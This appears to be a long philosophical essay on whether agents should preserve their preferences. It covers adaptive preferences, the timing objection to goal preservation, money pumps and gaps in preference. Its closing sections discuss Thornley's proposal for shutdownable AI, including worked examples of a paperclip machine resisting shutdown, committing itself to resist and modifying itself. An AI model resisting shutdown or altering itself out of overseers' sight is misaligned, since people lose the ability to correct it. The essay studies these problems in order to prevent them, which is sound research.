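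But someone else may have to decide for the mouse. Suppose its keeper has run out of cheese and can either buy more or give the mouse a drug that makes it prefer oats. The mouse now prefers cheese, but it doesn't object to being changed and would enjoy the oats just as much afterwards. The keeper can't decide by asking what the mouse wants, because the question is whether its present wants should count for more than its later ones.

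A five-year-old may want sweets at every meal, but a parent who made this preference permanent would seriously wrong the child. Parents change their children's preferences all the time, and we mostly expect them to. So the fact that someone has a preference isn't enough reason for a guardian to preserve it.

This matters for Nesov's proposal because anyone who built a singleton for humanity would be acting for billions of people, none of whom is autonomous in Nesov's sense. If rwallace falls outside the claim about autonomous agents, the builders can't cite that claim as evidence of what he wants. They would need a separate argument for acting on his behalf and a reason why his refusal shouldn't stop them.

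### Preferences that are not one's own

Philosophers also use "autonomous" to describe preferences. In this sense, a preference is autonomous if the person endorses it and it didn't come about through manipulation or a lack of options. This doesn't depend on how much power the person has. A prisoner can have many autonomous preferences he is unable to satisfy, and a dictator may be acting on wants that somebody else planted.

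In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) studied how a lack of options shapes what people want. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences that adjust like this adaptive. The adjustment happens without the person's awareness, which distinguishes it from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. Someone who realises that she will never be a concert pianist and sets out to enjoy playing for friends is deliberately shaping her own character.

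Suppose the council bans trees on the field. The owner, who valued the orchard at 1 and the meadow at 0.7, gradually comes to value the meadow at 1 and the orchard at 0.6. She hasn't learned anything new about either, and she doesn't notice the change. Ten years later the council lifts the ban, and at about the same time she gains the ability to make her preference permanent. By her present values, if her old preference returned, she would lose 0.4 for every year she then had an orchard instead of a meadow. By the four-step argument, she should therefore make her preference for the meadow permanent. If she does, she will be reflectively consistent, and she will always prefer the option that the ban left her.

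Nesov could reply that on ideal reflection, once she knew how the ban had affected her, she might go back to orchards. In that case her preference in his sense never changed, and she has locked in a mistake. This reply works only if the ban left her way of reflecting intact. Suppose the parking company secretly gives her a drug that makes her love car parks, glad of the drug, and indifferent to where her wants come from. She may then endorse the car park however long she reflects. Since the company caused both the desire and the endorsement, her approval can't show that the preference is her own, and we have to look at how she came to have it.

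By her present standards, she has no reason to look, and she will resist any attempt to restore her old preference. Greater power would make this worse. If she lived for ten thousand years and could influence the whole world, she would be autonomous in Nesov's sense while pursuing the company's goal.

Something similar can happen to a machine without a manipulator. *What I Think, If Not Why* predicts that, by default, a self-improving AI built with shallow insight will change itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Once it is smart enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, those values freeze permanently, even though neither the machine nor its builders would have chosen them.

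## The objection that rationality does not require keeping one's goals

The four-step argument concludes that an agent has a reason to stop its preference from drifting. But people often don't do things they have a reason to do, such as seeing a film, and this doesn't make them irrational. The claim that an agent makes a mistake if it knowingly lets a goal go is stronger, and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue against Omohundro and Bostrom's idea that rational agents will tend to keep their goals because this makes them better at achieving them. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, rwallace could know that his preference will drift, know how to prevent this, and do nothing, without being irrational.

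They distinguish two kinds of rationality. An agent is means-rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses its ends for good reasons. The machine that counts grains of sand on Boracay may be perfectly means-rational, whatever we think of its end. Only means-rationality matters here, because Bostrom combines his claim about goal preservation with the thesis that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. An ends-rational agent might examine its goal, find no good reason for it, and drop it.

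In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan set aside two other reasons for keeping a goal, morality and well-being. Gandhi may refuse the murder pill because he believes that killing is wrong, but Bostrom's claim is supposed to hold whether or not there are moral facts. Southan also imagined the last human on earth giving up her goal of having consistent values and adopting inconsistent ones. If consistency was good for her, she has made herself worse off, but that would be a mistake about her well-being rather than about means and ends, and a machine without well-being couldn't make it.

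### Marian and the blue wall

Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She paints all day and doesn't press the button.

On the first day Marian has the goal and does the painting it requires. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has a goal that painting would serve. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never means-irrational, because she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. It would be different if she kept the goal but poured away the paint, because she would wake up wanting a blue wall and have nothing to paint it with.

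Philosophers disagree about how to state the rule that Marian is supposed to have broken. On the narrow-scope reading, anyone who has a goal must take the means to it. On the wide-scope reading, anyone who has a goal must either take the means to it or drop the goal. Suppose the owner of the field wants an orchard but hates digging. Under the narrow-scope rule she must dig, while under the wide-scope rule she may give up the orchard instead. Dropping a goal therefore looks ordinary on the wide-scope reading. But even the narrow-scope rule applies only while an agent has the goal, so neither version requires Marian to paint on the second day.

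Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is only that dropping the goal is not irrational. The three philosophers also do not predict that AIs will change their goals. Their argument is about deliberate changes, not accidents, but Marian's case shows that it also covers drift that an agent foresees and could stop.

### The delay objection

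A critic on LessWrong replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue then and knows that it won't be unless she presses, so not pressing looks like a plain failure to take a necessary means to her goal.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't do something now that will leave it without the means to its goal later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time the failure happens, the agent no longer has the goal, so it never fails at a goal it still has.

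The critic replied that whether someone is means-irrational depends on whether she took the means she believed necessary while she had the goal, not on whether she achieved it. If Marian paints carefully and a lorry then knocks the wall down, she has failed without being irrational. If she never buys any paint and a neighbour happens to paint the wall for her, she was irrational even though she gets what she wanted. According to the critic, keeping the goal was one of the means Marian believed necessary.

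A precise version of the rule supports the critic. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out the philosopher John Broome's Instrumental Requirement, in which every condition concerns the same time t. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* gives three conditions:

1. The agent intends a certain end at t.
2. She believes at t that without a certain means the end would not come about.
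3. She believes at t that unless she then intends the means, it will not come about either.

If all three hold, rationality requires her to intend the means at t. Suppose Marian's button stops working at midnight. At noon she doesn't yet have to intend to press it, since she could still decide to at eleven that night. Just before midnight, the third condition holds too. If she still intends the wall to be blue but doesn't intend to press the button, she breaks the rule at that moment. The rule applies even when the means consist in keeping a goal, and whether or not she will mind the failure later.

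She can still satisfy Broome's requirement by giving up the blue wall just before midnight, because then she never wants the wall while neglecting the button. The timing argument therefore works better for someone who changes her mind than for someone who keeps her goal to the end and lets it lapse. An agent that expects its preference to drift over thirty years is in the second position, because it still has its present preference while it decides what to do about the drift.

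It also isn't clear that every agent can simply change its mind. A person can stop intending something without first deciding to stop. But a machine that chooses every action by its utility function will also use that function to decide whether to replace it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual conclusion that such a machine will never knowingly replace its utility function. This is roughly right, though bargains and threats can create exceptions.

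The reason Southan and colleagues give for their exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose the owner of the field knows at thirty that she won't care about orchards at sixty. Someone offers her a free covenant that would protect the trees forever, whatever she later wants. She wants the trees to survive but turns the covenant down, though she has nothing against it. The trees are cut down when she is sixty-one and no longer cares, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. A person who cares who will inherit her house but doesn't bother to make a will is in much the same position, since she will be dead and have no goals when her wishes fail. Most people would say that both women make a mistake. The covenant and the will are not goals, so the stated exception doesn't cover them, but the reason behind it does. Anyone who defends the exception has to either accept that neither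 woman makes a mistake or explain why a goal is a different kind of means from a covenant.

### Is the argument only about short-sighted agents?

Several commenters thought the timing argument applied only to agents that barely look ahead. One imagined a machine whose utility function counts paperclips. Each of its two available actions produces ten paperclips, but the second also replaces its utility function with one that counts cakes. If the machine considers only the next step, the two actions are equally good and it may take either. If it counts all the paperclips it will make in its lifetime, it will reject the second, because it would stop making paperclips once its utility function counted cakes.

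Another commenter pointed out that the machine usually has to look only two steps ahead to have a reason to keep its goal. An exception is a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect materials first and make the paperclips second. If killing people wouldn't yield any more paperclips in the second step, the machine can drop its ban on killing during the first step and still carry out the best plan. This works only because the plan stops after two steps. A machine that plans for a century is more likely to foresee a situation in which the ban would matter, and so to have a reason to keep it.

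Southan replied that the argument did not depend on short-sightedness. Marian knows exactly what will happen on the second day. An agent could look as far ahead as it liked and still think that the failure of its present goal won't matter once it no longer has that goal.

The two sides disagree about whether an agent fails by acting against a goal it has already dropped. In another of Southan's examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. A commenter argued that she should keep the goal, because she would refuse one cake if she dropped it and none if she kept it. Southan, who admitted that cake was not the best example, counted no failures either way. Declining the cake fails "the goal" but not "her goal", because Ronya no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

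So the charge of short-sightedness does not apply. Southan also rejected a comparison with Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which rewrites its goals to make them easy to satisfy. Southan said that dropping a goal avoids dissatisfying anything but need not satisfy anything.

An agent trying to have as few failures of this kind as possible would do best to have no goals. If frost ruins the orchard one year in ten, an agent that wants an orchard for ten years can expect one failure, which it would avoid by wanting nothing. Southan can avoid this result by treating means-rationality as a rule to obey rather than a score to improve. But Southan also says that keeping a goal is usually rational because it helps the agent achieve the goal. Pressing the button helps Marian only if the colour of the wall on the second day matters given her present goal. If it matters when she considers pressing,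 it is hard to see why it would stop mattering when she considers not pressing. A defender could answer that some reasons, like the reason to see a film, justify an act without requiring it. That would explain why Marian may press the button, but not why her reason to press is of this weaker kind when her reason to buy paint is not.

### What it takes to have a goal

One commenter suspected that Marian and Ronya didn't really have goals. If someone tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report he has no desire to finish, he is close to lying. At most, he will finish it if nothing he wants more comes up. On this view, a real goal involves a desire that guides the agent's decisions, including whether to keep the goal. *The Life-Goals Framework*, an essay on morality, similarly requires anyone with a life goal to have an "optimizing mindset", which includes caring about preventing changes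 to the objective.

Southan used "goal" to mean only an end that an agent intends to bring about. A machine without feelings might pursue such an end for its own sake and not mind losing it. Southan compared an altruist called Ally, an egoist called Egon, and an AI that wants to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may care about their goals in a way that the AI doesn't, but Southan still wanted an explanation of why either of them ought to protect those goals, and doubted that any would be convincing. Southan also told the commenter that the paper needed to say more about the nature of goals.

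Redefining "having a goal" to include protecting it can't settle the dispute. Every agent with goals would then protect them, but we would no longer know which agents have goals. The dispute depends on whether an agent that wants something also wants it to happen in a future where the agent no longer wants it, and this varies from one goal to another. A woman who wants to win tonight's chess game needn't mind losing interest in chess by next year. A father who wants his daughter to be safe usually wants her to be safe even if he stops caring about her, and would refuse a pill that made him indifferent. Southan's argument is convincing if Marian's wish for a blue wall resembles the chess player's wish, and much less convincing if it resembles the father's.

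Suppose an unfinished wall is a loss of 1 to Marian if she still wants it blue, and a loss of k, by the values she has on the first day, if she has stopped wanting it blue. Pressing the button is a nuisance, a further loss of 0.05, and even if she presses it, there is a 15 per cent chance that rain will ruin the job. The expected loss from pressing is 0.05 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.2, and the loss from not pressing is k. She should therefore press if k is above 0.2.

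The father's attitude corresponds to a k of 1, and Southan's argument to a k of 0. If k is 0, and pressing the button has no downside and is certain to lead to a blue wall, Marian loses nothing by pressing it or by not pressing it, so neither choice is irrational. But if pressing has any downside, she does better to let the goal go, which is a stronger conclusion than Southan and colleagues draw. Many goals probably have a k between 0 and 1, and a person may never have considered which of her goals she would want fulfilled after she had lost interest in them.

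Nesov's notion of preference allows any value of k, because an agent's ranking of complete histories can take account of what it wants at each point in them. His claim that autonomous agents want to preserve their preference assumes that k is high for much of what they value. The timing problem shows that he needs this assumption, but not that it is false.

Some reasons to expect a high k in machines don't depend on rationality alone. One commenter argued that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for very useful AIs that don't. The commenter also believed that attempts to describe an AI indifferent to changes in its goals had so far failed. Southan found this plausible but replied that the paper "has a narrow target". An argument from how people build machines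 applies only to machines built that way, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of almost any superintelligence.

Some philosophers doubt that merely having a goal gives an agent a reason to pursue it. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, considers the thought that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes value-based theories, on which the ends an agent has reason to achieve depend on what is valuable, not on what the agent wants. If such a theory is right, Marian has a reason to press the button only if a blue wall is worth having, and the paperclip machine has no reason to protect its values. It may protect them anyway, since a machine can be built to maximise paperclips whether or not it has a reason to. These theories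 therefore count more against the claim that inconsistent agents *ought* to want consistency than against the prediction that they will.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

Rationality might make agents more likely to keep their goals, even if it permits dropping them. Gallow (2024) tests this with decision theory in *Instrumental divergence*. He imagines a rational, superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some acts than others.

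Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a lasting preference may be useful to have even if it isn't rational to pursue one.

Gallow finds that in a single decision between two acts with fixed consequences, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. This changes if she will face another choice later. In his example, she can keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, a and b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about which outcome she gets. She then has no reason to change her desires. If they favour a, as half of the possible desires do, she is indifferent between keeping and changing them. If they favour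 b, as the other half do, she wants to keep them.

Sia might also care whether her desires change, perhaps because she enjoys novelty. She then has three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she can have the better of the first two. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If the values of the three outcomes come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two-thirds. If keeping them left her nine outcomes to choose from, and changing them still led to only one, the probability would be nine-tenths.

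This gives some support to the second step of the argument for consistency, that an agent's later actions depend on what it wants later. Sia tends to keep her desires because she can then expect her later self to choose what she now prefers. However, the calculation doesn't answer Southan and colleagues, because it assumes that Sia judges every future by the desires she has when she chooses. Someone who thinks a goal's failure stops mattering once the agent no longer has that goal would want a different calculation.

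Gallow also gives a case in which keeping a goal would defeat it. Sia repeatedly chooses which of two buttons to push, and at the moment she only wants to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other. If she follows her desires for ten rounds, she will push the left button five times, but if she avoids it to protect her goal, she won't push it at all.

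Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions that Sia might face, so he can't say how often she would keep her desires overall, though he expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions. A critic on LessWrong objected that Gallow's single-decision model is irrelevant because the theory he is testing is about agents putting themselves in a better position for later. This is a reasonable complaint about that model, but the finding on desire preservation comes from the two-stage model, in which Sia does put herself in a better position for later.

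The finding also doesn't show how much Sia would give up to keep her desires. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises this problem for Gallow's related result that Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later. An agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. Likewise, Sia might be 90% likely to keep her desires when she has to give up nothing to do so, and still decline to spend years learning how to make them permanent.

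*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Gallow and the timing problem as objections to the argument that AIs will resist being switched off. It adds that something can help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its goals overall. Marian may want free evenings and friendly neighbours as well as a blue wall, and the neighbours may hate blue. Letting the goal of a blue wall lapse could then serve most of what she wants, even by her present standards. Nesov's argument gives her a reason to preserve her ranking of complete outcomes, which takes the evenings and the neighbours into account, but not each separate goal that went into it.

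## The objection that gaps and conflicts in preference can be left alone

An agent can preserve its ranking of complete outcomes only if it has one. Its preferences may be circular, so that no outcome is best, or they may have gaps where it can't rank one outcome against another, as rwallace suspected his did. Omohundro expected an agent with circular preferences to waste resources until it repaired itself. The owner of the field might reply that she has lived with muddled preferences for years and sees no need to fix them. That reply is much stronger if her preferences have gaps than if they are circular.

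### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose she prefers the orchard to the meadow, the meadow to the car park, and the car park to the orchard. She has planning permission for the orchard, and a consultant will change it to either of the others for £10 a time. She pays him to change it to the car park, then to the meadow, then back to the orchard, each time gladly, because she prefers the new option to the one she has. She ends up with the permission she started with and £30 less. A hundred rounds would cost her £3,000. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own ranking.

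She can escape this one by looking ahead. If the consultant will make only three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers the orchard to the meadow. Accepting the second would therefore lead her back to the orchard, and she prefers the car park, which she would already have. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying £10 for a change she wanted.

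But a cleverer consultant can turn her foresight against her. This time she has no permission yet, and he makes up to three offers:

1. She can have the orchard for £10.
2. If she declines, she can have the meadow for nothing.
3. If she declines that too, she can have either the car park or the orchard for nothing.

At the third step she would choose the car park over the orchard. At the second she would therefore take the meadow, which she prefers to the car park. So if she doesn't pay at the first step, she will end up with the meadow, and she would rather pay £10 for the orchard. She therefore pays, although she could have had the orchard for nothing by refusing to pay, declining the meadow and choosing the orchard at the third step.

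She could resolve to decline twice and then take the orchard, but at the last step she would have to pass over the car park, which she prefers. Every way of keeping her £10 requires her to act against one of her preferences. She therefore has a reason to revise her circular preferences, though a weak one if she rarely meets such consultants.

### Gaps are not ties

The owner's preferences could have a gap even if they never run in a circle. She might be unable to rank the orchard against a playground for the village children. That doesn't mean she counts them as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be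 unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg.

In the same way, one more apple tree might not make the owner prefer the orchard to the playground. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the playground the same number as both the orchard and the orchard with an extra tree. The two orchards would then have equal utility, although she prefers the one with more trees.

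Let A be the orchard, A-minus the same orchard with one tree fewer, and B the playground. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank either against B. If she has A and someone offers to swap it for B, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A. If the same person then offers her A-minus for B, she may accept again. She can lose a tree this way even if she knew about both offers from the start. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump. Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends completeness and the other axioms behind utility functions as requirements of rationality.

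However, her preferences permit this loss without requiring it. She could refuse either trade without acting against any preference, and if she tosses a coin whenever she can't rank two options, she will lose the tree one time in four. With circular preferences, she could keep her money only by acting against one of them.

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) denies that rationality requires complete preferences. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of "at least as good as" judgements in which at least one option is strictly better than the next. This condition permits the owner's gap but rules out her earlier circle.

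### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that agents with gaps follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Once the owner has given up A for B, she must refuse A-minus. According to Thornley, an agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump that exploits gaps. The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

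To see why, suppose she turns down A in order to reach a later choice between X and Y. She knew what the choice would be, so at least one of these options, say Y, is not worse than A. The rule can forbid X only if X is worse than A, and it would make her act against a preference only if she also preferred X to Y. But then A would be better than X and X better than Y, so A would be better than Y, which contradicts the fact that Y is not worse than A.

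The rule can fail when she doesn't know what options she will have later. She might turn down A in the hope of getting B, then find that she can have only A-minus or an orchard with even fewer trees. The rule forbids both, though A-minus is the better of the two. Thornley would blame the loss on her ignorance, not her preferences.

The rule also makes her choices depend on the past. Imagine two women with identical preferences who must each choose between the playground and the thinner orchard. One has turned down the full orchard, and the other never had the chance to own it. The rule tells the first to choose the playground but allows the second to choose either. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for a preference between options to depend on past events in this way. Thornley replies in a later paper that anyone who builds an artificial agent only needs to know whether it can make a plan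 and stick to it, and that it certainly can. This is a good reply to a prediction about machines, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she is being irrational.

The rule also has a practical drawback, because she has to remember what she turned down. If she hands the field to trustees who share her ranking but don't know that she gave up the full orchard, they may accept A-minus. An agent that relies on this rule must therefore give its successors its record of past choices as well as its preferences.

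So far the rule has only prevented losses. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), also wants agents with gaps in their preferences never to pass up a sure gain. Suppose the owner has A-minus and knows that she can exchange it for B and then exchange B for A. If she makes only trades that she strictly prefers, she will refuse the first exchange and never get A, the full orchard. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses among whole plans, so the owner would see that the two exchanges lead to A and would not keep A-minus.

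A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads" the narrowing of the agent's choices, so the agent still loses its freedom to choose either option, only at the start. This is partly right. Once the owner has swapped A for B, she treats B as better than A-minus, just as she would if she had filled that gap. But she hasn't filled all the gaps. She may still keep the playground or swap it for the full orchard, even if the council adds a swing to the playground. If she had counted the two as exactly equal, the swing would have made her prefer the playground.

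### Do theorems rule gaps out?

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems". These are supposed to show that any agent which can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse than another by the agent's own standards. These writers argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility and have no gaps in its preferences.

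Thornley examined the theorems cited to show that an agent risks sure losses if no utility function can represent its preferences, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns rules for acting on observations, comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the need to avoid exploitation, but Thornley says he overlooked completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume complete preferences, so an agent with gaps can resist them too.

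One commenter thought Thornley was using an odd definition of a coherence theorem, and offered a small theorem in response. Suppose an agent has a definite price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip costs it money overall, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences doesn't give the agent a utility function. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

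Thornley also cites Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) among the works arguing against the idea that exploitation will drive agents to complete their preferences.

### Committing in advance to fill the gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent might fill its gaps to gain something, even if it could avoid losses without doing so. Four years earlier, Wentworth had written that there was nothing inherently wrong with an agent that refused to trade across its gaps. He and Lorell now model such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto any trade. The owner of the field, for example, might have one part that wants apples and another that wants to hear children playing.

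In their example, John and David share a pizza and will exchange it only for one that both of them prefer. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

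That contract may be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose that on 20 per cent of evenings they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, while on the other 80 per cent they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. If both men give up their vetoes, David will often lose the anchovy he likes. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide, when the two men sign, whether each of them gives up his veto for good:

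| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his, and David has a 25% chance of giving up his | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With the last contract, they eat anchovy as often as they would without one, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Both men expect to gain 0.2.

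Wentworth and Lorell generalise this in three steps:

1. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. It can then add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities that leave the third option as likely as before and make the better of the other two more likely at the expense of the worse.
2. If no such trio remains, we can sort the options into groups of ties and number the groups from worst to best. These numbers are a utility function.
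3. An agent with such a trio can therefore improve its prospects by committing itself, and will have reason to continue until none is left.

In the pizza example, the contract has a 25 per cent chance of producing the ranking pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Otherwise pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked relative to each other, but both now rank above mushroom, so we can treat them as tied.

The argument needs several qualifications, some of which Wentworth and Lorell supply. If John and David disagree about how often each offer will come, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though bets or insurance might help. They may also want a topping they dislike if they expect to exchange it later for one they love. The value of the disliked topping would change as they learned about other people's offers, so a fixed ranking might not serve them well.

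Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee does badly only because it judges each exchange separately. An agent that foresaw both would compare mushroom with pepperoni and make both exchanges, without filling any gap in its preferences. If the agent couldn't foresee the second offer, it wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

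Wentworth and Lorell had noticed a related problem. Their committee ignores the future when it trades but plans ahead when it draws up the contract. They suggest this could describe an agent whose preferences come from a designer, evolution or a training process. But then the designer has the reason to fill the gaps, and the argument no longer gives us grounds to expect that the agent will fill them itself.

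Thornley's reply works well when offers arrive in a known order. In the table, however, the two offers come on different evenings, so John and David can never exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If they know the percentages, they can still see that the last contract is better than none, but they benefit only if they decide in advance how to answer each offer. They can do this without changing what either of them likes. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the commitments in their argument might work better as policies than as fixed preferences.

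The gain also depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the owner of the field must choose between the orchard and the playground. Later, she will be able to exchange either the playground for a better orchard or the orchard for a better playground, with equal probability. If she can't tell which exchange will be possible, she has a 50 per cent chance of missing an improvement whatever she chooses, so committing herself in advance doesn't help. If the chance of the better orchard were 60 per cent, she could cut the risk to 40 per cent by committing herself to the playground. Thornley points out that she could reduce the risk further only by foreseeing the offers, and then she could take the improvement without filling the gap.

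Some trades are also impossible to reverse. One commenter pointed out that a contract can't help John and David if it depends on bringing one of them back from the dead. Another replied that such an exchange has a probability of zero, so the gap doesn't affect what the pair do. But then they would gain nothing by filling it. The first commenter then imagined the two men slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat that can save only one of them might come. Here the choice could arise, but neither man would agree beforehand to let the other have the place, so they would probably never sign a contract.

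### A machine with a deliberate gap

Wentworth became more interested in the argument after Thornley proposed using gaps in preference to make AI systems safer. A machine that wants to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could make more if it kept running. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, which ends when it shuts down. The machine would prefer making ten paperclips in two days to making nine. But it would have no preference between any two-day life and any three-day life, however many paperclips it made in either.

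Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of choice, which differs from Nesov's sense. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

In practice, a machine can't choose exactly how long it will run, but it can make a longer life more likely. In one of Thornley's examples, it can let people switch it off or use up resources to resist:

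| Choice | Runs for one day | Runs for two days | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

A machine that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer life wouldn't give anything up to change their probabilities, just as someone with no preference between several flavours of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. A machine with no such preference therefore allows shutdown, because it makes one more paperclip that way whichever length its life turns out to have.

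This works only if the machine keeps its gap. Thornley thinks money pumps give it no reason to fill the gap, because it can make a plan and stick to it. A trader would also rarely find the gap in use. A competent agent gives every possible length of life some probability, so it never has to choose between a life that is certain to last one day and another that is certain to last two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will rank all the options it meets in use, though gaps remain between the artificial options its trainers use. To rank an option, it works out the expected utility for each length separately and adds these up, ignoring how likely each length is.

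The four-step argument even gives the machine a reason to keep the gap. If it came to care about its expected total of paperclips, it would resist shutdown in the example above. Resisting is worse by its present preference, whichever of the two lengths its life turns out to be.

Thornley admits that there are exceptions. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, the machine will run for two days and make 1 paperclip. If the coin lands tails, it must choose between allowing shutdown and resisting:

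| Choice after tails | Runs for one day | Runs for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 80% chance, 1 paperclip | 20% chance, 6 paperclips |
| Resist | 20% chance, 1 paperclip | 80% chance, 5 paperclips |

After tails, the machine allows shutdown, because allowing it is no worse if the machine runs for one day and better if it runs for two. But before the toss, its possible two-day lives also include the one that follows heads. If it would allow shutdown after tails, its average over two-day lives is (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.6, or about 1.8 paperclips. If it would resist, the average is (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9, or about 2.8. One-day lives yield 1 paperclip either way. Before the toss, the machine therefore wants to commit to resisting.

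The machine's preference between allowing and resisting reverses when the same third possibility, heads, is mixed into both, which violates one of the axioms behind utility functions. Thornley acknowledges that the machine might modify itself as a result, but expects this to be difficult and to use up significant resources. If the machine gives both lengths equal weight, it will not bind itself when doing so means losing more than about half a paperclip in every possible life. Thornley adds that it would use the method that takes the fewest resources and probably wouldn't hide it, so people could notice and switch the machine off. These replies are less reassuring if the machine can change its own code with few resources and people can't easily see the change. Thornley and colleagues have trained some simple agents to have such gaps, with good results, but we can't infer from this what a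 machine able to rewrite itself would do.

### A new preference or only a policy

The owner with circular preferences can protect her money with a policy only if she is willing to act against one of those preferences, whereas the owner with a gap needs only a policy, as long as she can foresee the offers. Nesov's definition of preference allows such a policy because it covers what should be done in every state of knowledge, including knowledge of what one has already turned down. An agent could therefore be reflectively consistent in his sense while leaving many outcomes unranked, and it would preserve those gaps along with the rest of its preferences.

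But drift can still do harm when preferences have gaps. Suppose that at thirty the owner has the full orchard and can't rank it against a playground. By forty she prefers playgrounds, so she swaps. By fifty she prefers orchards again, even thin ones, and swaps the playground for A-minus. By the ranking she had at thirty, neither swap gave her something worse than what she had just before, yet together they left her with one tree fewer.

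The rule about past choices would have prevented this, but only if she still followed it at fifty and remembered what she gave up at forty. So at thirty she has a reason to make the rule last, even if she doesn't mind how her tastes change. She could do this with a covenant that lets any future owner replace the orchard with a playground, but forbids anyone to replace the playground with a smaller orchard.

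## The view that an agent should leave room for its values to change

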